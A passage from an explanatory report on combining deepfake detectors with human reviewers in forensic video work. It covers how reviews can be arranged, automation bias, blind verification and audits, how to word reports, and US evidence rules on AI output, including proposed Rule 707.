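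The quickest arrangement is to show the reviewer the detector's output first. The reviewer sees "fake, 87%" beside the video, watches the video, and accepts or overrules the label.

The unit can instead have the reviewer judge first. The reviewer watches the video with the label hidden and records "real" or "fake" and how sure they are. They then see the output and give a final answer.

Another possibility is to keep the judgements separate, so that the reviewer never sees the detector's output and a rule fixed in advance combines the two results. For example, the unit might accept the answer when the reviewer and detector agree, and otherwise ask another reviewer who has seen neither answer.

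Lastly, the detector can sort the videos. It settles those with very high or very low scores by itself, and reviewers judge the rest.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Output first | No record of what the reviewer would have thought unaided | A wrong label that the reviewer goes along with |
| Judgement first | A full unaided viewing of every video | A wrong label that matches the reviewer's own first mistake |
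| Separate judgements | Another reviewer whenever person and detector differ | A mistake that the first reviewer and the detector share |
| Detector sorts | Extensive testing of the thresholds, and only hard videos for reviewers | Any mistake to which the detector gives an extreme score |

### Showing the output before or after

Experiments have found it hard to show that reviewers do better when they judge an item before seeing the AI's answer, even though people who see an answer early tend to stay close to it. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) compared deepfake detection in a large online sample who saw AI advice either alongside the item or after an initial evaluation. Advice improved detection, but its timing made no difference. How far people trusted the AI did matter, and they adjusted that trust during the task according to what they expected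 the AI to be able to do.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, ran three experiments with a face-matching program that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the last experiment, 86 people judged 120 pairs. They judged a third of the pairs without help and a third with the program's answer shown alongside. For the remaining third, they judged first and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and they could then change their mind. Final accuracy was about the same with both kinds of help, but the errors differed. The rates below are calculated from the published breakdown of decisions.

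| Measure | Answer alongside the faces | Answer only after a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs overruled | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong outputs matched by the final decision | 28% | 38% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The final decisions in their experiment suggest the opposite. The results differ because they counted over-reliance only when the program's answer appeared on screen. In about two-thirds of the cases where the final decision matched a wrong output, the person had made the same mistake as the program before seeing anything. Because the two agreed, no conflict appeared to prompt the person to look again. Strictly speaking, this is a shared mistake rather than reliance, but the final decision is still wrong. The program was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so the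 rates depend heavily on those few faces.

Letting reviewers request the output is not a simple solution either. In another of the experiments, 80 people could request the program's answer and did so on 26.5% of pairs. They followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically. This helped when the answer was right, but their overall accuracy did not change. Another 77 people could request a similarity score to go with the program's answer. They seem to have done so mainly when they already doubted the answer, and they then tended to reject it even when it was right.

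The better reason for having reviewers judge a video before they see the tool's answer is that an audit needs a record of that first judgement. To catch mistakes that the reviewer and the tool share, the laboratory can send a random sample of the videos they agree on to another reviewer who has seen neither answer.

### Combining separate judgements

The rule in which another person breaks ties between reviewer and detector comes from *Beyond AI advice*, which calls it a hybrid confirmation tree. The paper compares the rule with ordinary advice on ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, fake hotel reviews and Groh's deepfakes. The researchers simulated the rule rather than testing it live. They took judgements that people had made without help, paired those people in every possible way, and calculated what the rule would have decided.

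The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the smallest gains could be due to chance. On the deepfake videos, it gained 4.6 points and needed another person for 42% of them. Groh's participants averaged about 73% with advice, so the rule would have reached roughly 78%, the same as the model alone.

The gain comes from how each arrangement settles a disagreement. Across the datasets, advised people who disagreed with a correct output switched to it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time. Advice worked better when the output was wrong, because advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the output only 47% of the time. The tools were right on 77% of cases, so the tie-breaker rule gained more than it lost.

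If each person is right with probability *p*, the tool is right with probability *a*, and all errors are independent, then:

accuracy of the rule = *pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

The three terms cover the cases in which the first reviewer and the tool are both right, the tool is wrong but both people are right, and the first reviewer is wrong but the tool and the tie-breaker are right. The second case is the dangerous one because both people have to be right to correct the tool. Two reviewers who are each right 66% of the time would both be right only 44% of the time, so on a fake from an unfamiliar generator the rule does worse than one reviewer alone.

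The formula also shows when a detector is not worth consulting. On the phone videos tested by Postiglione and colleagues, where detectors did little better than guessing, the rule would raise accuracy only from 78% to about 80%, and 48% of the videos would need another reviewer. If a second person replaced the detector and a third broke ties, accuracy would reach 88%, but each video would need an average of 2.3 people instead of 1.5. The real gain would be smaller because people often miss the same fakes.

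Even when the software explained its advice, the rule was more accurate than advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. But the rule depends on having competent people. It was less accurate in three comparisons, all involving hotel reviews that people judged correctly 51% of the time and the software 87%. When someone from the strongest third broke the ties, people in the weakest third gained 17 points more from the rule than from advice. A laboratory with one excellent examiner and several beginners should therefore save the examiner for disagreements.

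### Averaging people and detectors

A laboratory can average everyone's estimate of the probability that a video is fake, instead of taking a vote. Postiglione and colleagues did this for their two sets of 1,000 videos, giving more weight to people and detectors that had been accurate on other videos. Each video had about six human ratings. They also counted confident errors, meaning estimates more than 70 percentage points from the truth, such as giving a fake video a 20% chance of being fake. All figures below are percentages.

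| Who judged | DF40: accuracy | DF40: confident errors | Phone videos: accuracy | Phone videos: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 17.1 |
| One detector | 61.0 | 27.9 | 53.7 | 31.7 |
| People combined | 89.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 1.0 |
| Detectors combined | 86.9 | 0.1 | 60.7 | 0.9 |
| People and detectors | 94.1 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 0.0 |

On the DF40 benchmark, people and detectors combined did clearly better than either group alone. On the phone videos, which are closer to the car-park case, the detectors did not improve accuracy, and nearly all the improvement came from asking more people.

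Averaging removed every confident error, partly because it pulls estimates towards the middle. If the people give a fake video a 10% chance of being fake and the detectors give it 50%, the average is 30%, which no longer counts as a confident error but still gives the wrong verdict of "real". The combined group got 7.6% of the phone videos wrong. Even so, a moderate estimate is useful if the laboratory treats it as a reason to investigate further.

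Postiglione and colleagues also report that the people's combined judgment and the detectors' combined judgment were never both confidently wrong about the same video, and take this as evidence that the errors are independent. The numbers are too small to show that. On the phone videos, the people made eight confident errors and the detectors seven, so chance alone would probably have produced no overlap. The kinds of error are more informative. Across both sets, 22 of the people's 27 confident errors were fakes they accepted, while all eight of the detectors' were genuine videos they flagged.

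Confidence was also a better sign of accuracy in people than in detectors. On the phone videos, people's average confidence was 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, compared with 82% and 80% for detectors. So a rule could reasonably give more weight to a reviewer who is sure about a particular video. It should not give more weight to reviewers who say they are good at the task, because participants' earlier statements about their ability did not predict their accuracy.

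### When a pair beats its better member

The most encouraging result with trained specialists comes from face matching. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave very difficult pairs of faces to 184 people and four algorithms. According to UNSW Sydney, which took part in the study, 87 were trained facial examiners and 13 were super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability. Individual accuracy ranged from near chance to perfect in every group. The best results came from combining one examiner's ratings with the scores of the best algorithm.

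Kokje and colleagues describe the accuracy of that combination as perfect. This refers to how well the combined scores ranked the pairs in a test with only 20 of them, so it does not mean that such a team never errs. The examiners did not see the algorithm's scores, and the researchers combined the two sets of ratings afterwards. The result is therefore evidence for having examiners and the algorithm judge separately, but not for showing examiners the algorithm's output.

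Combining people and algorithms may work partly because they reach similar accuracy in different ways. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found that forensic examiners, super-recognisers and neural networks all differed in how they made decisions. Examiners worked slowly and favoured neither answer, whereas super-recognisers decided quickly, with high confidence and a relatively strong tendency to answer "same person". A police unit that used a super-recogniser to break ties might therefore become more accurate overall but wrongly identify more innocent people.

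Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

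That pattern fits the face-matching volunteers who scored below the software advising them. It suggests that human review of a detector is most likely to help on material where people outperform the software, such as phone footage. But as *Beyond AI advice* notes, research on human–AI collaboration has mostly studied advice, so the average loss is weaker evidence against combining judgements that people and software have made separately.

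### Letting the detector settle the clear cases

Sorting saves the most labour. In the earlier example with two thresholds, the detector decided 1,060 of 2,000 videos and left 940 for reviewers. It got 60 of its decisions wrong, and no reviewer would see those videos. Even if reviewers judged all 940 correctly, overall accuracy would be at most 97%.

The arrangement also depends on the detector's mistakes getting middling scores. DecopyAI would have classed most of the HeyGen fakes as clearly genuine, so reviewers would not have seen them. The reviewers would see only difficult videos, and their accuracy on these is likely to be lower than in a test with a normal mix of easy and difficult ones. The laboratory should measure their accuracy on those difficult videos, and should regularly have people judge a random sample of the videos the detector settled.

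A safer version uses the score to decide how many people look at an item. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) tested this in a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 80,000 women, reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading Versus Standard Double Reading*. In standard reading, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading.

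A police unit could likewise assign one reviewer to every video and add a second when the software gives it a high score. The medical result may not carry over, because forgers can design videos to evade the software, a problem that doesn't arise with tumours.

### Sequential unmasking

Information other than the detector's label can also sway an examiner. An examiner who knows that the neighbour has a conviction for assault may look at the video differently. Sequential unmasking gives examiners information in stages and has them record their findings at each stage. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed it for DNA work in *Sequential Unmasking*. An analyst interprets the mixed DNA from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's profile, so that the profile cannot influence how the analyst reads a faint signal.

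For the car-park video, the stages might be:

1. The examiner receives the file, the claimed phone model and the question to answer.
2. The examiner studies the file and records each trace and how sure they are of it.
3. The examiner receives test recordings from the woman's phone and compares them with the file.
4. The examiner learns that the neighbour says somebody altered his mouth, and looks at that area again.
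5. The examiner sees the detector's label and heatmap, and records whether they change the conclusion.

The list omits the neighbour's conviction because it has no bearing on whether the file is genuine. His claim about the mouth is harder to place, because it helps the examiner decide where to look but could also lead them to see a fault that is not there. In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) suggest ordering information by how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it might bias the examiner. On those criteria, the claim belongs after the general examination.

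The examiner may revise an earlier finding but must keep the original entry and explain the change. If the conclusion moves from "inconclusive" to "inconsistent with an original" at stage 5, readers of the file can see that the new conclusion depends on the detector. Given the experiments on timing, a laboratory should not expect the order alone to make examiners much more accurate.

Someone has to withhold the information from the examiner. In larger laboratories, a case manager can speak to the investigator and pass on only what the examiner needs. In a small unit, the person who takes the complaint may also be the examiner and will already know too much, but the unit can still run the detector last.

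### Blind verification

In blind verification, a second examiner analyses the same item without knowing what the first one concluded. Brandon Mayfield was wrongfully arrested after an FBI examiner matched his fingerprint to one from Madrid, and another examiner and a unit chief confirmed the match. A review by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006) found that the verifier knew the first result and that this may have influenced the check.

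Suppose an examiner reaches 1,000 conclusions, 50 of them wrong. A blind verifier, who doesn't know the examiner's conclusions, might make the same mistake in 10 of those cases and catch the other 40. If a verifier who knows the conclusions defers to them in half of those 40 cases, that verifier catches only 20 errors and misses 30. Either way, every report carries two signatures, so a reader can't tell which kind of check took place.

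Fingerprint research suggests that blind checks can catch many errors. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners, who wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1% of comparisons and wrongly excluded the right person in 7.5%. The researchers compared different examiners' conclusions on the same prints and found that an independent examination would have detected all the false matches and most of the false exclusions. It would have missed the rest because more than one examiner made the same mistake on some prints.

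A verifier can sometimes infer the first examiner's conclusion even when it is hidden. If a laboratory verifies only identifications, every request reveals that the first examiner made one. The same would happen if a video unit sent only its "fake" findings for checking, so it needs to include videos that the first examiner considered genuine or inconclusive. The verifier must not see the detector's output either, because the same wrong label could mislead both examiners, and their agreement would then look like independent support.

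Many laboratories also carry out technical review, in which a colleague reads the notes and checks that they support the conclusion. The colleague has to know the conclusion to do this. Technical review can reveal a skipped test or a faulty argument, but it does not provide another opinion on the video.

### The effort of disagreeing

A review arrangement that seems sound can fail in practice because disagreeing with the AI takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that people correct AI errors less often when doing so takes extra effort. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Everyone could mark a figure as incorrect, but half then had to enter the correct one.

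Those who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections because of the extra effort. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

The balance depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the scored part of the experiment, four of the seven figures were wrong. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour could raise overall accuracy even though more of the tool's errors got through.

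Police systems often have this imbalance. An officer can accept a label with one click but has to write a page to overrule it. Requiring one sentence of reasons for either choice would remove the imbalance, though Beck and colleagues did not test this. They did test a bonus for the most accurate participants, which made no meaningful difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that did not fit the definitions they had been given, so reviewers may need better knowledge of the subject more than better motivation.

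Forensic staff may behave differently from these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent where specialists did tasks that resembled their real work. However, radiologists were badly misled in the mammogram experiment described earlier, so a laboratory has to measure automation bias in its own reviewers.

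### An audit with known answers

The laboratory mixes items whose correct classification is already known into the normal workload. In an invented example, it adds 200 such videos, and the detector is right about 180 of them.

| | Reviewers accept the output | Reviewers overrule it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Detector wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The reviewers caught 8 of the detector's 20 errors but overruled 9 of its 180 correct outputs. They were right on 179 videos (171 + 8), or 89.5%, while the detector alone was right on 90%. Over-reliance was 60% (12 of 20) and under-reliance was 5% (9 of 180). With over-reliance at 60%, the check would raise accuracy only if reviewers overruled fewer than 8 of the 180 correct outputs (4.4%).

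The half-point difference is too small to prove that the review does harm. The over-reliance figure is also rough, because it is based on 20 videos, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. But the laboratory has no evidence that its reviewers make the results more accurate, so it should stop describing their agreement with the detector as confirmation.

### What to change after the audit

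The laboratory should start with the 12 wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, and check what the reviewers recorded before seeing the label. If they were right at first on eight of the 12 and then switched, the output is misleading them, and keeping their judgements separate from it should help. If they were right at first on only two, hiding the label would make little difference. The laboratory would then need to give reviewers better evidence, such as the original file and a test recording from the same phone, or find better reviewers.

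The nine needless corrections need a different remedy. The laboratory could send all 17 overruled videos to another reviewer who has seen neither answer and let that person decide. If that reviewer is right with probability *p*, the expected number of correct results is 171 + 17*p*, which exceeds the detector's 180 when *p* is above 53%. With a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, expected accuracy rises to 92.3% with only 17 extra viewings. This second review does not fix the 12 accepted errors, because nobody questioned those videos.

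The laboratory also needs to know whom the errors would hurt. If all eight errors the reviewers caught were genuine videos labelled "fake", and all nine they added were fakes they let through, the review protects people like the woman but harms people like her neighbour. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with the result. If they use it to order a queue, the laboratory could reasonably drop the review and save the time. If they use it to close a complaint or charge someone, the laboratory should keep a person in charge and fix the review.

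Showing reviewers their mistakes helps, but it does not prevent all further errors. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) had people judge audiovisual deepfakes again after telling them which answers had been wrong. They improved, but many repeated old errors, made new ones or abandoned answers that had been right. The laboratory should therefore repeat the audit after any training, using videos the reviewers have not seen.

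### How forensic laboratories run blind tests

An audit measures ordinary behaviour only if reviewers don't know which items are tests. Most forensic proficiency tests are open, so examiners know they are being assessed and may take more care than usual. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2016) found that only about 10% of such laboratories used blind tests in 2014.

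The Houston Forensic Science Center has one of the best-documented blind testing programmes. Its quality staff prepare mock cases and submit them as if they came from the police, with ordinary packaging and paperwork. Analysts know the programme exists but not which cases belong to it. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 in six disciplines, including digital and audio/video work. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

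Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, report roughly two and a half years of results from the centre's fingerprint section. The 144 mock cases contained 376 prints. Examiners made no false identifications, but they did make other kinds of error. With so few cases, the study could have missed a low rate of false identifications.

A unit that reviews videos could copy the method with staged recordings like those suggested earlier for testing a detector. A colleague would submit them through the normal complaints desk, and the quality manager would keep a sealed list of the true answers. The manager would also have to stop anyone from acting on a mock complaint, so that officers don't pursue the actors in the recordings.

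## Reporting the result and defending it in court

If the car-park case reaches court, the lawyers and the judge will learn about the examination mainly from the examiner's written report. The report needs enough detail for them to find mistakes in the examination and for another examiner to repeat it.

### What goes into the report

Under SWGDE's guidance, an examiner can conclude that a file is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the result is inconclusive. A detector's score is not one of these conclusions. An examiner who uses a detector should report its output as one test result among several and explain how it affected the conclusion.

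A detector's output also needs more documentation than the results of older tests. If the examiner reports an editing program's tag, anyone with the file can look for it. A detector's label depends on a model the vendor may have since replaced and on choices of frames and thresholds that the label does not show. General guidance like SWGDE's cannot supply error rates for every product and kind of recording, so the laboratory has to add its own.

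The table shows invented entries for the car-park video, assuming that the woman sent it through a messaging app.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| File and question | Hash of the file received. Has anyone altered the neighbour's mouth or words? |
| Tool | Product name, version 4.2, date of the run |
| Settings | 20 frames exported in a lossless format, labelled "fake" if their average score exceeds 0.80 |
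| Tests on similar material | 400 phone videos sent through the same app. The procedure labelled 120 of 200 fakes and 20 of 200 genuine videos "fake" |
| Opinion before the output | Inconclusive, because of blur at the lower lip |
| Output | Average score 0.86, label "fake" |
| Opinion after the output | Inconclusive |
| Disagreements | A second examiner, who saw neither the output nor the first opinion, found the file consistent with an original |
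| Other evidence | A new recording from the same phone, sent through the same app, shows similar blur |
| Limits | The procedure caught only 8 of the 40 test fakes that altered just the mouth. These tests cannot detect a staged scene |

The examiner's opinions from before and after seeing the automated label both belong in the report. Otherwise, a judge could treat the label and the examiner's conclusion as independent findings even if the label had changed the examiner's mind.

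The report should also list every detector the examiner tried. Suppose five detectors each flag 10% of genuine videos. If their errors were independent, at least one would flag a given genuine video 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower, but a report that mentioned only the detector that labeled the video fake would still mislead its readers.

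In US criminal cases, the prosecution has a further reason to keep unwelcome results. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), it must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant. A "fake" label from the police's detector could help the neighbour, so his lawyer may be entitled to see it even if the examiner considers it a false alarm.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the software gives a video a score of 0.86, and the examiner's draft reads: "The software found the video 86% fake." A reader could take this to mean that 86% of the frames are fake, that there is an 86% chance that the video is fake, or that the software is right 86% of the time. None of these follows from the score. The sentence also leaves out how often the software flags genuine videos and the examiner's own opinion.

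A defensible version is longer:

> "I ran 20 frames of the video through the detector named above, version 4.2. Their average score was 0.86, and our procedure labels a video 'fake' if that average is above 0.80. In our test on phone videos sent through the same app, the procedure labelled 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine videos 'fake'. It detected only 20% of fakes that altered just the mouth. The score is not the probability that this video is fake. My own examination was inconclusive before I saw the score, and the score did not change my opinion."

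From these figures, a "fake" label is six times as probable for a fake video as for a genuine one. The probability that this video is fake also depends on how common fakes are among such videos. If one in ten is fake, the label raises the probability only to 40%. Concluding from the label alone that the video is six times as likely to be fake as genuine is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, although here the mistake would help the defendant.

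The ratio of six is also an average over all the fakes in the test. The neighbour says somebody altered his mouth, and for fakes of that kind the ratio is only two (20% against 10%). An examiner who reported only the average would make the label look three times as strong as it is for the question the court has to decide.

Some readers will see only the summary. It could read: "A detector labelled the video 'fake', but it also gives that label to about one in ten genuine phone videos. My own examination was inconclusive." This leaves out the settings but keeps the false-alarm rate and the examiner's opinion, because the label is hard to interpret without them.

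A reassuring result needs the same care. If the detector had returned "real" and the examiner had found nothing wrong, the report should state that the listed tests found no sign of alteration. Calling the video genuine would go beyond what the tests support, because they could have missed an unfamiliar kind of fake and would not reveal that the scene was staged, such as a rehearsal for a play.

### Conversations with a chatbot

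An examiner may also ask a general-purpose AI model about a video or use one to draft the report. The prompts then become part of the method, because a differently worded question can produce a different answer. Another examiner would need the exact wording, the model's version and the full reply to repeat the test.

US courts have started to decide whether the other side may see an expert witness's exchanges with AI. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) describes two civil cases with opposing results. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts, treating them as part of her methodology. In *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, a district judge in Nevada protected an expert's prompts but required disclosure of AI-written case summaries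 that the expert had consulted. The Connecticut order is on hold while a district judge reviews it, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

The same article gives an example of such a log from a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion. An engineer whom 3M had hired as an expert produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history in the middle of his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury returned a verdict of $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. The log may not have caused that result, but the other side could use it to argue that the expert had started from his client's preferred answer. A forensic examiner who typed "explain why this video is fake" would face the same attack.

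These disputes concern civil cases, and criminal cases have their own disclosure rules. While the law is unsettled, the safest course is to keep the whole log and write every prompt assuming that an opposing lawyer may read it aloud.

### What a US judge has to decide

A federal judge applies different standards to the video and to an expert's opinion of it. To authenticate the video under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering it needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party claims. The woman's testimony that she filmed the argument and that the video shows what happened would normally be enough. The jury then decides whether to believe her.

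Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, is stricter. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule has stated this standard of proof explicitly only since 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as questions of how much weight to give the testimony.

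If the examiner relies on a detector, Rule 702 applies to the detector too. The laboratory's test on 400 phone videos is relevant to whether the method is reliable, and its use of the same messaging app is relevant to whether the examiner applied the method reliably to this video. An examiner with only the vendor's accuracy figure might satisfy neither requirement. SWGDE observes that practitioners often struggle to justify their trust in their tools scientifically, and Rule 702 makes this a legal problem too.

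Some state courts ask instead whether specialists generally accept a method. A Washington trial court did so in *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in which the defence offered a phone video that its expert had enhanced with AI software. The judge excluded the enhanced version, partly because forensic video examiners had not generally accepted the method. The ruling doesn't settle whether detector results are admissible, because the software was used to alter the video, not to test whether it was genuine. But detector results could fail the same test. In MacDermott's survey, more respondents called AI detection tools ineffective than reasonably effective.

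Defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them, which affects who should testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a case in which a forensic expert told a jury what an absent analyst had reported about a drug test. It held that disclosing such statements violates that right when they are testimonial, which broadly means they were made for use in a prosecution. Furman reports that most lower courts seem to read the decision as also barring an expert from relying on the absent analyst's report. In the car-park case, the prosecution would be safer calling the examiner who studied the video than a supervisor who had read the notes.

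The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to a detector's output, because hearsay law works by making the person who made a statement available for questioning, and a detector cannot be cross-examined. Under Rule 702, the expert has to answer questions about the detector instead.

### The gap when nobody can explain the output

A party might offer a detector's output without an expert. An investigator could testify, "I uploaded the video and the program returned 'fake'", without knowing anything about the program's errors. In a similar example from Furman, the witness to a face recognition result merely "pressed the button". The party could instead offer a printout with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which covers records that an electronic process generates. The certificate can establish that the printout came from the program, but not that its result was correct.

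Rule 702 refers to a witness who testifies as an expert, so it does not clearly cover either route. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result, but the party has to meet only the low standard of proof for authenticity. A witness who knows less than an expert might therefore face a less demanding test than an expert would.

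The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) recommended releasing it for public comment, and *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2025) published it that August. The published version applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence if a witness had given it. The output then had to meet Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

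### For and against Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association were among those who thought a rule was timely. They argued that parties already present AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

Others doubted that this happens often enough to need a rule. Written testimony in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) called the situation improbable and quoted an analysis that described such evidence as risky for the party offering it. Witnesses at the first hearing were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association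 considers the rule redundant.

The charge of redundancy has some merit. Rule 701 already bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge, so a judge could stop the investigator from repeating the detector's label. But Rule 701 is hard to apply to a certified printout, which contains no witness's opinion. The gap therefore seems real for printouts, even if few parties have tried to use it.

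WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supports keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argues that the draft rule would let more of it in. A rule that sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert can imply that lawyers don't need to call one. Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

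Rule 707 would also have done little for people like Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after a face search. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, and prosecutors dropped Dillon's case before trial. If most of the harm from machine output occurs during investigations, a rule for trials can prevent only a small part of it.

### The 2026 revision

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. It revised the text to meet several objections but did not release the new version for comment. Furman sets out the revision, which replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and repeats the four requirements of Rule 702. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, and the party would have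 to give the other side reasonable notice.

The committee's draft note lists questions that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people or material in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and can get access to it
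- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

Even without a new rule, these are useful questions for a laboratory to answer before it buys a detector. The three commercial detectors that Rettinger and colleagues tested would do badly on several of them, because their makers disclose neither the design nor the training data. Under the note, a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain it, but an expert could overcome the problem by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. That would be hard to show for a detector with a recall of 70%, like FaceOnLive in that test, if a party offered its "real" label as proof that a video was genuine.

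The revision partly addresses WLF's objection from three months earlier by normally requiring an expert. LCJ, a group that comments on court rules, raises a remaining problem in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. An expert might persuade the judge before trial that a tool is reliable and then not testify at trial. The jury would see the tool's output, but the other side would have nobody to question about it. The draft note acknowledges this and suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong.

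The new definition creates another problem because it may cover a good deal of ordinary software. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A detector clearly fits. Magnet Verify's plain-language conclusion may also fit, even though a fixed decision tree produces it. A noise map probably does not, because it makes no prediction and leaves the verdict to the examiner.

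### The Boston meeting and after

The committee consulted outside specialists about the revised rule in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and without that distinction nobody can tell when the rule applies. In another session, representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that authenticating audio and video would become harder. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that warning alongside the small number of challenges judges have reported so far.

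The committee appeared split, according to Baker Botts. In early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, which must approve any proposal, is due to meet on 5 January 2027 (PolicyRisk, *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect.

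Until then, anyone challenging a detector's output in federal court has to use the existing rules. The draft note can still help, because a lawyer can already put its questions to an expert under Rule 702.

### When someone calls the video a deepfake

Courts have already handled deepfake claims, mostly without detectors. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California civil case, the plaintiffs submitted a video that appeared to show a witness supporting them. The judge concluded that it was a deepfake, based on its metadata and on signs in the video such as the speaker's flat voice and repeated facial movements. She said the court lacked the means for a forensic analysis. She dismissed the case as a sanction.

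A judge can manage without an examiner when a fake is crude. But Groh's paid participants caught only 57% of deepfakes unaided, and a judge without an examiner is in a similar position. Compression can also make a genuine speaker look odd, and people can alter metadata. When the penalty is losing the whole case, these are strong reasons to get an examiner's opinion first, although it costs money.

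*State v. Amyda*, an Iowa case from 2026, raised the opposite problem. One side suggested that a video might be a deepfake, but that alone did not keep the video out. If it had, any party could exclude damaging footage by pointing out that deepfakes exist. The neighbour is therefore unlikely to get the video excluded by calling it fake unless he can support the claim.

The advisory committee has drafted Rule 901(c), which would codify this principle. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the other side would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from someone who was there, which normally satisfies Rule 901, would not usually be enough at this stage.

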